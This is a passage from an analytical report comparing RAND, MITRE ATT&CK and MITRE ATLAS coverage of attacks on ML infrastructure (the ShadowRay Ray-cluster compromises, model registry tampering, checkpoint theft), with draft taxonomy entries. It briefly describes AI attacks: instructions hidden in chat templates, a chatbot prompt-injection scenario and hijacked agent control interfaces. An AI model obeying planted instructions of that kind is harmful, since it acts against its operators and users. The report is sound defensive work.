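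RAND interviewed 32 experts and had them rate, on a five-point scale, how feasible the attack vectors were for five classes of attacker. The classes range from roughly one person with some security training, a few days and $1,000 to about 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion. RAND then defined five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. A measure against a vector generally belongs to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use that vector. Eight of the vectors are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company that is not worried about states can address them later. The ratings are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Still, ATT&CK has no comparable way to decide which mitigations a particular company needs.

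RAND's categories also match the controls more closely than T1190 does in some places. RAND separates flaws that have a patch from reported flaws that have no patch or only a partial one, and warns that keeping software up to date is not enough against the second group. T1190 doesn't make this distinction, although M1051 (Update Software) depends on a patch being available.

Checkpoints are another example. ATT&CK splits checkpoint theft among four collection techniques, depending on where the thief found the file. RAND has one vector for less secure copies of sensitive data, explicitly including checkpoints left over from training. Its real incidents come from outside AI, such as attackers taking user data from Uber's backups, but the vector leads directly to controls. At SL2, the company regularly searches its network for copies that break its rules, or prevents people from making them.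 At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and staff cannot make extra copies on their own. ATT&CK's division is better for an investigator who needs to find the right log, while RAND's is more useful to someone trying to leave fewer files to steal.

RAND's list is less help with Ray. It puts the Ray vulnerabilities under intentional compromise of the ML supply chain, which fits poorly because the ShadowRay attackers broke into running clusters and did not tamper with Ray itself. It puts Kubernetes consoles that companies left open without a password under alternative access schemes, and MongoDB databases left open in the same way under incorrect configuration. Requiring a login would have closed all three. Analysts using the list could therefore disagree about how to classify an open control interface, just as they could when choosing between T1190 and T1133.

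The list also leaves out most tampering, because RAND considers only the theft of weights and excludes training-data poisoning and model integrity from its scope. The bank would find little in the list about protecting the name "champion". It could be a template for entries on checkpoint access, but not for entries on all attacks on ML workflows.

### How much data may leave

At SL3, RAND would have even authorised staff work through restricted software rather than read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND points out that a function returning one weight at a time is unsafe, since a thief can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. Any limit therefore has to apply to the total number of weights returned.

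RAND suggests letting approved researchers run any code they like beside the weights, but capping their output at 1 gigabyte a month each. A thief with one account would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy a 1-terabyte model. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its file, because compressed versions work well. That reduces the time to about eight years, so the cap is still strong against one dishonest employee, but it is much weaker against a group because ten researchers working together could finish in ten months.

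It also protects only large models. If the bank's fraud model were 100 megabytes, a thief could take it with a tenth of one month's allowance. For a small model, the bank would have to rely on permissions and on keeping few copies.

Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. These limits do disrupt some work, because many existing tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights. A training cluster must also read whole checkpoints when a job restarts, so a limit makes more sense at the edge of the cluster than on the storage itself.

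### Later lists and standards

RAND has since extended the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 vectors in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, most of them from the 2024 list, which remains RAND's framework for weights. Candidate vectors had to pass a five-part test, which required, among other things, that each vector need different security measures from the others and that security professionals be able to tell it apart. Strom and colleagues also ask whether a behaviour needs different controls, but only as one consideration among several.

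Under Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' test, submitting a job to an open Ray service and corrupting Triton's memory would be separate entries, because requiring a login stops the first and a patch stops the second. Attacks on an open Ray service and an open Docker interface would probably share an entry, because requiring a login stops both. This supports dividing T1190, but not necessarily into ML and non-ML entries.

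Another RAND catalogue, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), describes 31 classes of weakness in AI systems themselves, most of which differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws. A jobs service without a login has an ordinary flaw, so the catalogue is aimed at a different problem.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor on controls. It is a draft for companies that expect attacks by the most capable states, and it aims for RAND's highest security level, SL5, covering tampering as well as theft. Systems that can read the weights would sit in isolated enclaves that run only signed code, and researchers' AI-run experiments would take place outside them. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so the limit would hold even if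 an attacker controlled the software. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they are unsure whether companies could still train one model across several sites. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5, and a bank with a fraud model would not need that level of security.

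Thiergart and colleagues wrote their guidance for AI under the existing headings of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The hardware cap, for example, comes under a general control called "Prevent Exfiltration". MITRE could do the same with its own mitigations by keeping M1035 as a general class and adding a sentence under T1190 about requiring a login for any service that runs its users' code.

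## Which AI-specific entries already exist?

If ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, already describes attacks on ML workflows well, MITRE has little reason to add similar entries to ATT&CK, because defenders can use both catalogues. ATLAS has useful entries for tampering with models and stealing them, but none for submitting a job to someone else's cluster.

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics, such as initial access and exfiltration, correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access means gaining some use or knowledge of a model, and AI Attack Staging means preparing to attack one, for example by training a similar model to practise on.

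Each technique has a description, one or more platforms and a maturity grade. The platforms are predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves) and enterprise, which is the label for most of the conventional techniques. No platform covers the clusters, registries and servers that people use to build and run models. The entries also contain no detection strategies or analytics, so they don't make up for the weaknesses of DET0080.

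The maturity grades run from Feasible through Demonstrated to Realized, which means that real attackers have used the technique. About half of the 101 techniques are Demonstrated, most of the others are Realized, and five are Feasible. MITRE can therefore list an attack in ATLAS before any real attacker has tried it, which its rules for new ATT&CK techniques do not allow. However, the grades don't capture everything attackers have done. OS Credential Dumping (AML.T0090) is graded Demonstrated, although the ShadowRay attackers stole password hashes, according to MITRE ATT&CK.

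### Entries borrowed from ATT&CK

Twenty-eight of the ATLAS techniques link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, and some add nothing to it. For example, ATLAS has its own Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049), which lists databases, file-sharing services and network devices as examples and doesn't mention AI. An analyst looking in ATLAS for a better description of the attack on an open Ray cluster would find the same label.

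ATT&CK's definition includes misconfigurations, whereas in ATLAS MITRE describes the weakness as "a bug, a glitch, or a design vulnerability". An analyst who applies AML.T0049 to Ray therefore has to treat the missing authorisation check as a design fault, as the researchers who reported it did. An analyst who agreed with Anyscale that the operator was at fault would have no obvious ATLAS label.

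The entry for Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) has only one sentence, about stealing AI artifacts by traditional methods, and a link to ATT&CK's exfiltration tactic. Data from Information Repositories (AML.T0036) gives SharePoint, Confluence and SQL Server as examples, but not MLflow or any other model registry.

MITRE has adapted other borrowed entries to AI. Active Scanning (AML.T0006) mentions scans for tools used in AI development and operations, which describes the search for open Ray dashboards well. Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) adds that stolen credentials may let an attacker change AI artifacts. Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000) covers the use of a stolen token in place of a login, so it would apply to an intruder who had copied a Ray cluster's shared token. These additions help readers who work with AI systems, but the underlying behaviour is the same as in ATT&CK.

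### Nothing for job submission

No ATLAS technique covers submitting jobs to a cluster's scheduler. The closest label for running the submitted code is Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050). Its description includes Python but, like ATT&CK's version, leaves out the service that started the program.

MITRE added the lateral movement tactic in October 2025 and warns that attackers may move towards "model registries, experiment trackers, vector databases, notebooks, or training pipelines". These are most of the parts of an ML workflow, but a tactic describes only an attacker's goal. The techniques that refer to this tactic concern stolen passwords, tokens and session cookies. None describes an intruder using a scheduler to run code on every machine in a cluster, as the attackers in ShadowRay 2.0 did.

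ATLAS is more precise about a similar attack on AI agents. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed control interfaces for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw, and some required no login. O'Reilly could tell the assistant to run commands, and in at least one case this gave root access inside its container. AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) describes that step well, because it covers attackers who use the tools an agent's owner has given it, without having to exploit a flaw in them.

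ATLAS has a similar gap for an open Ray cluster, where a stranger can submit jobs. An analyst can record this kind of misuse for an agent but not for a scheduler. Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) would apply only if the stranger's job started an AI agent. MITRE could reasonably leave ordinary infrastructure to ATT&CK, but ATT&CK has no entry for job submission either.

### ShadowRay in both catalogues

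ATLAS has a case study of the first ShadowRay campaign (AML.CS0023), and its summary explains the attack better than ATT&CK's record, C0045. In C0045, MITRE refers only to attackers exploiting a vulnerability on exposed Ray servers. In the ATLAS summary, MITRE writes that Ray's Job API "allows for arbitrary remote execution by design" and that the default configuration may expose a cluster to the Internet. A defender who read this would know to examine the jobs service.

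Both accounts mention Anyscale's argument that Ray belongs on a controlled network, but only the ATLAS summary adds that scans may miss the vulnerability because its CVE entry is disputed. C0045 relies entirely on Oligo Security's report, while the ATLAS case study also cites Anyscale and the security company Protect AI. The case study includes an estimate by Oligo's researchers that the compromised machines were worth nearly $1 billion, a figure that does not measure what the attackers earned. C0045 gives more detail on the victims, who included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma.

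MITRE revised the case study in July 2026, but the ATLAS summary still includes an important outdated claim, that Ray does not offer authentication. Ray's developers added authentication in version 2.52.0. ATLAS has no case study of ShadowRay 2.0.

An analyst could also try to rewrite C0045 with ATLAS techniques alone. The table shows the closest match for each of its ten labels.

| Label in C0045 | Closest ATLAS technique | Difference |
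|---|---|---|
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | ATLAS does not mention misconfiguration |
| Python (T1059.006) | Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) | ATLAS has no separate entry for Python |
| Unix Shell Configuration Modification (T1546.004) | Reverse Shell (AML.T0072) | ATLAS fits the reported behaviour better |
| Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | None | Escape to Host (AML.T0105) covers only breaking out of a container or virtual machine |
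| Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) | None | ATLAS cannot record the download of the miner |
| Encrypted/Encoded File (T1027.013) | None | ATLAS covers disguised prompts but not disguised commands |
| Obtain Capabilities: Tool (T1588.002) | Software Tools (AML.T0016.001) | Very little |
| /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow (T1003.008) | OS Credential Dumping (AML.T0090) | ATLAS does not name the files |
| Compute Hijacking (T1496.001) | Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | ATLAS can record the victim's loss but not the mining |
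| System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016) | None | ATLAS has no entry for network settings |

Reverse Shell is an improvement, because ATT&CK's label for that row was wrong, but most of the other differences favour ATT&CK. ATLAS has no technique for resource hijacking, in which attackers use a victim's machines for their own purposes, so it has no entry for mining. This is surprising, since mining is the best-documented thing the attackers did with the clusters. Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) covers attackers who run up a victim's bill, for example by flooding a model with requests, and MITRE explicitly distinguishes it from resource hijacking.

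An analyst would therefore need ATT&CK to describe ShadowRay properly, which means that ATLAS adds little to the labels for this campaign. This is only a minor criticism of ATLAS, since MITRE links it to ATT&CK throughout.

### Tampering with a registered model

ATLAS is more useful than ATT&CK when an attacker replaces a stored model, such as the bank's fraud model. ATT&CK has different labels for altered weights (T1565.001) and for a model that carries code (T1080), so an investigator who does not yet know what changed cannot tell which label applies.

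Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) covers both. It applies to any malicious change to a model artifact or the components packaged with it, so the investigator could use it at once and choose a sub-technique later:

- Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) covers altered weights.
- Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) covers added or removed layers and processing steps.
- Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) covers malicious code in a model file.
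- Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) covers changes to the templates and settings that prepare text for a language model.

MITRE added the entry on prompt construction in July 2026, along with a case study of research by Pillar Security and Fujitsu. The researchers hid instructions in the chat templates packaged with language models and left the weights unchanged. The attack worked on eighteen models from seven families. A company that compared only the weights with a trusted copy would not have noticed the change.

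AML.T0018 does not describe how the attacker got the altered model into production. The closest entry is Container Registry (AML.T0010.004), a sub-technique of AI Supply Chain Compromise. In it, an attacker sends a manipulated container image to the victim's registry and overwrites an existing name or tag, and automated systems then fetch the image. This would describe the attack on the bank almost exactly if "container image" were replaced with "model version". As written, it applies only if the bank packages its model in a container image.

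Such an attack appears practical. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 misconfigured private container registries on the Internet, about 70 percent of which also allowed outsiders to write to them. Images in the registries contained over 1,000 different AI models. ATLAS records this as an exercise, and the researchers did not report that anyone had replaced a model.

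Other entries could also fit the same step. The Model sub-technique (AML.T0010.003) applies if the bank downloaded a model that somebody had already compromised. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115) covers attackers who distribute malicious models through "public or shared distribution channels". A bank's internal registry is arguably a shared channel, although MITRE seems to have had public model-sharing sites in mind. Two analysts who agree on AML.T0018 might therefore disagree about the second label.

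Moving the name "champion" back to the older version 3 is harder to classify because nobody has manipulated a model or published a poisoned one. Masquerading (AML.T0074) covers attackers who manipulate an object's name, and its current text includes systems that follow an old name to an attacker's model. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 demonstrated a related attack when they reclaimed a deleted author's name on Hugging Face and published malicious models under it. They got their code to run through model catalogues in Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The bank's payment system also relies on a name, but Masquerading is a poor fit because version 3 is a genuine model that the attacker has not disguised.

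Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) covers a victim loading a malicious model. According to MITRE, the attacker does not need to exploit a software vulnerability, because an artifact can misuse functions that the serving software intentionally supports. This entry fits a malicious Triton backend better than T1190 does. However, it is a sub-technique of User Execution (AML.T0011), in which the attacker relies on someone else to load the artifact. An attacker who sends a load request to Triton's management interface does not need anyone else, and ATLAS has no technique for that request.

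### Copying a checkpoint

ATLAS's AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) covers the theft of models, datasets and data about a model's use, wherever the victim stores them. None of ATT&CK's four collection techniques identifies a stolen checkpoint as a model. An analyst could label a theft from a cloud backup with both ATT&CK's T1530, to point to the right log, and AML.T0035, to show that the thief took something related to AI.

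The extra label would also help with the attack that broadcasts weights from a running SGLang server. Someone counting model thefts could search one technique instead of four. They would still have to read every case, because a stolen dataset gets the same label as a stolen model. They might also miss some thefts, since an analyst working only in ATLAS could label the theft of a checkpoint on a GPU machine as Data from Local System (AML.T0037).

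Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) describes the thief's complete knowledge of the model's structure and weights after the theft. MITRE notes that an attacker can use this knowledge to prepare attacks offline, where the victim is unlikely to notice. The entry helps explain why the theft matters, but it describes a level of access, not how the attacker got it. AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004) similarly records the harm to the company.

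ATLAS separates copying a model's files from imitating the model through its public interface. Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) covers attackers who send a model many questions and train another model on the answers. In one case study, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to its Claude models with about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. Such a campaign leaves evidence in account and query records. Copying a checkpoint may leave no trace there, so the distinction helps with detection as well as counting.

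Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007) covers the step before a theft, when an attacker searches a victim's private systems for models and datasets. It would apply to exploiting the MLflow flaw that let any logged-in user list every registered model.

None of the 68 case-study summaries describes a real intruder copying a checkpoint from a company's private storage. The ShadowRay summary mentions only that attackers could steal "valuable information".

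### What ATLAS adds on controls

Several ATLAS mitigations fill gaps in the advice under T1190. One of them, Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (AML.M0019), is to require authentication for API endpoints. This would have kept strangers away from the SGLang functions that were open when the operator had not set an API key. The company with the open Ray jobs service needed something similar, but the mitigation is about access to production models, so a Ray operator could reasonably think it did not apply to a service that accepts jobs.

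Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) recommends access controls on internal model registries and limits on who can reach production models. If the bank had let only a few people change registered models, most employees and intruders could not have replaced version 7. The advice does not distinguish between reading a model and changing it, or mention names such as "champion", so the bank would have to work out those permissions itself.

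Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014) recommends checking the cryptographic checksum of every artifact. Unlike ATT&CK's Code Signing, it clearly covers a file that contains only weights. The check works only if the attacker cannot also change the recorded checksum, which is a good reason to sign the checksum. Like a signature on the model, the check would not stop an attacker from moving "champion" to an older version. MITRE assigns this mitigation to data preparation and model building, but not to deployment. The bank would also need the check at deployment, when its payment system loads the model.

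ATLAS's Vulnerability Scanning (AML.M0016) is a general control that MITRE has adapted to AI. MITRE advises companies to scan model files for unsafe code, including files too damaged to load fully. The advice on damaged files matches a real case in which ReversingLabs, a security company, found models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell and then failed to finish loading. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them because it relied on loading the whole file.

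Encryption (AML.M0012) protects a stored checkpoint from a thief who cannot get the key, but it is less useful against an intruder on a machine that runs the model. Researchers at the security company Skyld showed this on a small scale with the Google Photos app for Android, which kept some of its models encrypted. They captured those models after the app had decrypted them. A GPU machine that loads an encrypted checkpoint has the same weakness, because it usually has to decrypt the weights before using them.

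The advice on logging is less helpful for ML workflows. AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) covers the inputs and outputs of deployed models and the actions of AI agents. A company could follow it fully and still have no central record of Ray jobs, registry changes or large reads from storage. Limit Model Artifact Release (AML.M0001) mentions checkpoints, but only to advise against publishing them.

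Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (AML.M0036), which MITRE added in July 2026, recommends caps on the time, memory and computing power that a request or inference job can use. Similar caps on a Ray cluster could reduce a miner's earnings, but they would have to be high because a legitimate training job may need every GPU for days.

ATLAS has no general mitigation for closing unnecessary public ports or installing software updates, which were the most useful controls for Ray and Triton. A company that used only ATLAS to choose its controls could protect its model files well but leave the server that stores them exposed.

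### AI techniques in version 20 of ATT&CK

MITRE's announcement of ATT&CK version 20 also lists "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the additions to Enterprise ATT&CK. "AI-enabled" presumably refers to attackers who use AI as a tool, and "AI-focused" to attacks on AI systems. In the only AI-related campaign that the announcement describes, attackers used AI as a tool to help breach Mexican government infrastructure.

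The announcement does not mention job schedulers, model registries or inference servers. The term "AI-focused" would also cover a technique for hijacking an AI assistant, so it is weak evidence that ATT&CK now covers ML workflows.

Recent work on ATLAS has concentrated on agents and language models, which Cunningham and Dotter (2026) single out as an area of growth. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* describes a project in which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense worked with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase to expand the catalogue. The project also produced material for rehearsing attacks. Cunningham and Dotter name one scenario, prompt injection against a company's chatbot, in which an attacker's text makes the chatbot disobey its instructions.

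In the July 2026 data, 27 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques apply only to AI agents. That emphasis is understandable, because agents can act with little human oversight and researchers have demonstrated many new attacks on them. MITRE has had fewer ML infrastructure incidents to work from. ShadowRay is the only one of the 68 case studies in which attackers take over a cluster that runs ML jobs.

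## What would entries for ML workflows say?

Neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS has an entry for submitting a job to someone else's cluster, and ATT&CK has no single label for replacing a registered model or copying a checkpoint. The three drafts below follow ATT&CK's format and show what such entries could say, but MITRE has not written or proposed any of them. MITRE's past decisions about containers, virtual machines and software pipelines give some idea of whether it would accept them.

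### How MITRE has filled similar gaps

In 2021 MITRE added techniques for attacks on containers. ATT&CK already mentioned containers in a few entries, such as Implant Internal Image, but these did not fully describe such attacks for defenders. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense compared public reports of real attacks with Microsoft's list of attacks on Kubernetes. *The evolution of a matrix* (Ante and Bajzek, 2021) explains that the Center preferred to use an existing technique where it could.

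The existing techniques were enough to describe how attackers get in. The Center matched what Microsoft called "application vulnerability" to Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) and "exposed sensitive interfaces" to External Remote Services (T1133). By that precedent, an open Ray dashboard belongs under T1133, although MITRE filed ShadowRay under T1190.

Attackers' next steps often needed new entries. Running a command in a container became Container Administration Command (T1609), starting a new container became Deploy Container (T1610), and creating a Kubernetes CronJob became Container Orchestration Job (T1053.007). Many other items on Microsoft's list came from research rather than real attacks. One of these, CoreDNS poisoning (tampering with the service Kubernetes uses to look up names), did not get an entry because nobody had seen an attacker do it.

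MITRE has since created two more entries for attackers who misuse a management service to run commands on other machines. *Cloud Administration Command* (2023) covers services such as Azure RunCommand, which lets cloud customers run scripts on their virtual machines (T1651). *ESXi Administration Command* (2025) covers the equivalent for ESXi, VMware's software for hosting virtual machines (T1675). The ESXi entry has only two procedure examples, a hacking group and a piece of malware, and MITRE cites the same report for both.

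Version 18 added an entry with even less evidence behind it, Container CLI/API (T1059.013), which covers attackers who control containers through command-line tools or programming interfaces. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2025) lists one example, the group TeamTNT. MITRE acknowledges in the definition that an attacker who uses these tools to start a container is also using Deploy Container, and that one who runs commands inside it is also using Container Administration Command. MITRE therefore accepts some overlap between entries.

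The same release introduced Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677). According to MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), attackers insert malicious code into the automated process that builds and tests software. They may edit the process's configuration file or a script it refers to, or propose a change from outside the project that triggers part of the process. The definition would apply to any company's pipeline, whatever the software is for.

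Some of the victims make AI software. MITRE cites a 2024 attack that hijacked Ultralytics, an AI library, to mine cryptocurrency, and the procedure examples for T1677 include a group that compromised the LiteLLM gateway. T1677 describes both attacks without mentioning AI. All five procedure examples cite reports that MITRE retrieved in 2026, so the entry probably had no procedure examples when it was first published and relied on the incidents cited in its definition.

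### Submitting a job to a cluster

| Field | Illustrative draft |
|---|---|
| Name | Cluster Job Submission |
| Tactic | Execution |
| Definition | Adversaries may submit a job to a service that runs its users' code on a group of machines. The service may require no login, or the adversary may use stolen credentials or send the job through a user's browser. |
| Exclusions | Exploiting a flaw that lets code run outside a job; using a container, cloud or ESXi administration service; creating a job that runs on a schedule; changing a software build pipeline |
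| Observable events | The service accepts a job from an unfamiliar account or address; the job starts processes on several machines or contacts a new external host; someone deletes the job's record |
| Log sources | Job records (Application Log Content), Process Creation, Network Connection Creation |
| Mitigations | M1035: require a login and close the service to networks that do not need it. M1018: limit who can submit jobs. M1054: run unreviewed code on machines that hold no secrets. |
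| Documented procedures | ShadowRay: attackers submitted jobs that opened reverse shells and printed password hashes. ShadowRay 2.0: attackers submitted jobs that installed malware on every working machine in a cluster. |

Because the draft entry belongs to the execution tactic, analysts would use it alongside the label for how the attacker got in (T1190, T1133 or T1189). They could then find all the cases with one search.

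The definition does not mention machine learning. A cluster that runs weather simulations has the same weakness if it accepts jobs from strangers. If the entry covered only ML, an analyst would have to find out what the victim used the cluster for before choosing a label.

ATT&CK has several similar techniques, so entries need to state their exclusions carefully. MITRE often does this with a short contrast. In its entry on direct connections to cloud virtual machines, for example, MITRE explains that these usually give an attacker a console, whereas Cloud Administration Command covers running scripts. A cloud provider's own job service is a harder case. The Cloud API sub-technique of *Command and Scripting Interpreter* covers attackers who run commands through a provider's programming interfaces, so an analyst could reasonably use both labels.

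The mitigation about secrets comes from Poisoned Pipeline Execution, where MITRE advises companies not to run unreviewed code or, if they must, to run it on isolated machines without access to secrets. The second option suits a research cluster well, because the company can keep its database passwords off the machines even if nobody has time to review the code.

MITRE could adapt its detection advice for cloud virtual machines. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Cloud Administration Command* (2025) tells defenders to look for commands from unexpected users, then compare the cloud provider's records with the processes on the machine to confirm that the commands ran. A cluster operator could similarly compare job records with processes on the worker nodes. The strategy also recommends looking for commands outside maintenance windows, but this would not work on a cluster where engineers submit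 jobs at all hours.

A general definition can still come with specific detection advice. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for ESXi Administration Command* (2025) names `esxi:hostd`, the log of ESXi's management service, as a source and lists the requests to look for in it. A strategy for job submission could name Ray's job records and add other schedulers later.

The draft meets MITRE's requirement for real use. Two unconnected groups have submitted malicious jobs to Ray clusters, and public reports describe what the jobs did. That is at least as much evidence as MITRE had for ESXi Administration Command. However, both groups attacked the same product, and MITRE prioritises common behaviour. A documented attack on a different scheduler would make the case much stronger.

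It is less clear whether the draft is necessary, because MITRE could widen an existing technique. Container Administration Command would cover Ray if its definition included services that run code on a cluster. Some of MITRE ATT&CK's advice for that technique would be useful, such as requiring authentication and limiting what each user may do. But much of the other advice is about containers, such as making their file systems read-only, and a Ray cluster may not use containers.

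Software Deployment Tools (T1072) is another candidate, and it would also cover the spread from machine to machine in ShadowRay 2.0. But it deals with systems that a few administrators use to manage many computers, whereas a whole research department may submit jobs to a cluster. Detection advice written for those systems would probably produce too many false alerts on the cluster. Widening either technique would still improve on the present labels.

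### Tampering with a registered model

| Field | Illustrative draft |
|---|---|
| Name | Registered Model Manipulation |
| Tactic | Impact, if the attacker wants wrong answers; lateral movement, if the model carries code to the machines that load it |
| Definition | Adversaries may alter a trained model in an organisation's own store, or change which stored version its systems load, so that they use a model the organisation has not approved. |
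| Exclusions | Tampering before the model reaches the organisation; altering a container image; altering training data; changing weights only in a running server's memory |
| Observable events | A model file changes but its version number does not; a name such as "champion" moves to another version outside a planned release; a server loads a file whose hash is not on the approved list |
| Log sources | Registry records (Application Log Content), File Modification, Cloud Storage Modification |
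| Mitigations | M1045: sign approved models and the record of which version is in use, and check both on loading. M1018: let only a few accounts change registered models. |
| Documented procedures | No known case in a company's own registry; a proof of concept exists for MLflow (CVE-2026-2651) |

The draft lists two tactics because an investigator may find the altered file before learning what it was for. ATT&CK allows this, and Strom and colleagues place Process Injection under both defence evasion and privilege escalation because attackers use it to hide and to gain higher rights. The bank's investigator could apply the new label as soon as version 7 failed a hash check, and choose between the tactics later. The label would also cover moving "champion" back to the old version 3, an attack that ATLAS does not describe well.

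An attacker could change the bank's model without touching the registry directly. If the bank retrains its model through an automated pipeline, the attacker could edit the pipeline's configuration file, and the pipeline would register the altered model as usual. Poisoned Pipeline Execution may describe the edit, but the change to the model would still need its own label.

MITRE would probably reject the draft today because no real case has been reported. It left out CoreDNS poisoning for the same reason, though that attack also looked practical. Strom and colleagues point out that most incidents never become public, so attackers may already have replaced registered models without anyone reporting it.

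Existing entries could cover most of the draft. MITRE could state in Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) that stored data includes models and the names that select them. Or it could widen Implant Internal Image (T1525) to cover models, which would keep MITRE's link to code signing. But T1525 is a persistence technique, so MITRE would also have to add impact as a tactic to cover an attacker who only wants certain fraudulent payments to go through.

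### Bulk access to checkpoints

| Field | Illustrative draft |
|---|---|
| Name | Model Checkpoint Collection |
| Tactic | Collection |
| Definition | Adversaries may read all or most of a trained model's weights from storage, a registry or a running server, so that they can use or study the model elsewhere. |
| Exclusions | Imitating a model by sending it questions; reading only settings or descriptions; moving the weights out of the network, which is exfiltration |
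| Observable events | An account that does not run training jobs reads every file of a checkpoint; machines read a checkpoint when no job is restarting; a server receives a request to broadcast its weights |
| Log sources | File Access, Network Share Access, Cloud Storage Access, registry and server records (Application Log Content), Network Traffic Flow |
| Mitigations | M1018: limit which accounts can read weights. M1057: limit how much data can leave. |
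| Documented procedures | No known case of an intruder copying a checkpoint from private storage; researchers have found flaws in MLflow and SGLang that would allow it |

The list of log sources is long because the draft covers theft from several kinds of system. An investigator could not tell from the label alone which log to open first, and ATT&CK's existing collection techniques are better for deciding that.

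Reading every file is also a weak sign by itself, because engineers who test or compress a model do the same thing. Defenders who look for reads of "all or most" files could miss a thief who copies a checkpoint a few files at a time over several weeks. To catch this, they would need to add up each account's reads over a long period.

The evidence for model theft is no stronger than for tampering, since neither ShadowRay report describes attackers taking a model. Strom and colleagues warn analysts not to assume a technique was used unless a report states it or the attack could not have happened any other way.

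The existing collection techniques can easily cover this draft entry, with ATLAS's AI Artifact Collection as a second label. The main exception is the attack that broadcasts weights from a running SGLang server, but a single proof of concept doesn't justify a new entry.

### Is it only the target that is new?

A sceptic could say that all three drafts describe familiar behaviour against new targets, because a checkpoint is just a valuable file, a registered model is stored data, and a job scheduler is another service that runs commands remotely. On this view, if MITRE accepted the drafts, it would have no good reason to refuse an entry for any other valuable system.

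Changing the target and checking what else changes makes the objection easier to judge. Strom and colleagues do not include the target's value among their criteria for separating techniques.

The objection is right about checkpoints, because stealing one is like stealing an unreleased film. A studio may also keep copies of a film on a local disk, on a shared drive and in the cloud. The thief would use the same commands, and the same logs would record them. A cap on outgoing data works against both thefts because both files are large. Training jobs that restart do make checkpoint theft harder to spot, but that calls for better detection advice under the existing techniques.

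Generic techniques mostly cover attacks on registered models too. An attacker replaces a registered model the same way as a container image, by overwriting a version or moving a name, and signing protects both. The main difference is that changed weights can alter a company's decisions without running any code. That matters to the victim, but ATT&CK already covers attacks on decisions under Stored Data Manipulation. A combined label would be convenient for investigators, though that is a weaker reason to add a technique than a new behaviour would be.

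The job scheduler is a less clear case. As with an attack on a Docker server, the attacker sends a command to a service whose purpose is to run commands. But a single Ray job can put work on every machine in the cluster. The evidence is also in different records, and normal use is harder to describe because so many people are allowed to run any code they like.

The sceptic's argument would also count against entries that MITRE has already accepted. ATT&CK has separate techniques for misusing remote-execution services in containers, cloud virtual machines and ESXi, although the attacker does much the same thing in each. It has no general technique that would cover a scheduler outside these environments. MITRE could combine them all into one technique, which would satisfy the sceptic and still give job submission a proper label.

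The reply is limited because MITRE's choices about ESXi show what it has been willing to accept, not that those choices were right. And if Ray is the only scheduler that attackers misuse in this way, a general definition would hide the fact that the entry describes one product. Evidence from other schedulers would settle that question, but the two ShadowRay campaigns do not provide it.

### Where MITRE could put the new material

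A new technique is the most visible option, and job submission is the only draft with enough evidence to justify one. Cloud Administration Command and ESXi Administration Command are close precedents. A technique would put the definition, detections and controls in one place, however the attacker reached the cluster.

A sub-technique would be a smaller addition, but it has to be a specific way of carrying out its parent technique. MITRE could list job submission under Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), beside Container CLI/API. Ray's jobs service passes commands to a shell instead of interpreting them itself, but so does Docker in many cases, so the fit is tolerable.

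Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) seems a more natural parent because of its name, but its sub-technique Container Orchestration Job is defined in terms of scheduled tasks, so analysts might not look there for a job that runs immediately. Before version 18, MITRE ATT&CK did advise defenders to watch for ordinary Kubernetes Jobs, which run once, as well as CronJobs.

MITRE could also create a platform label for ML workflows, as it did for ESXi in version 17. In the release announcement, Robertson and Pennington report that MITRE adapted 34 existing techniques to ESXi and wrote four new ones. MITRE considered a broader platform for similar virtualisation software but decided against it because reports of real attacks were mostly about ESXi. ESXi also has its own operating system, while some of its rivals rely on Linux or Windows, which ATT&CK already covers.

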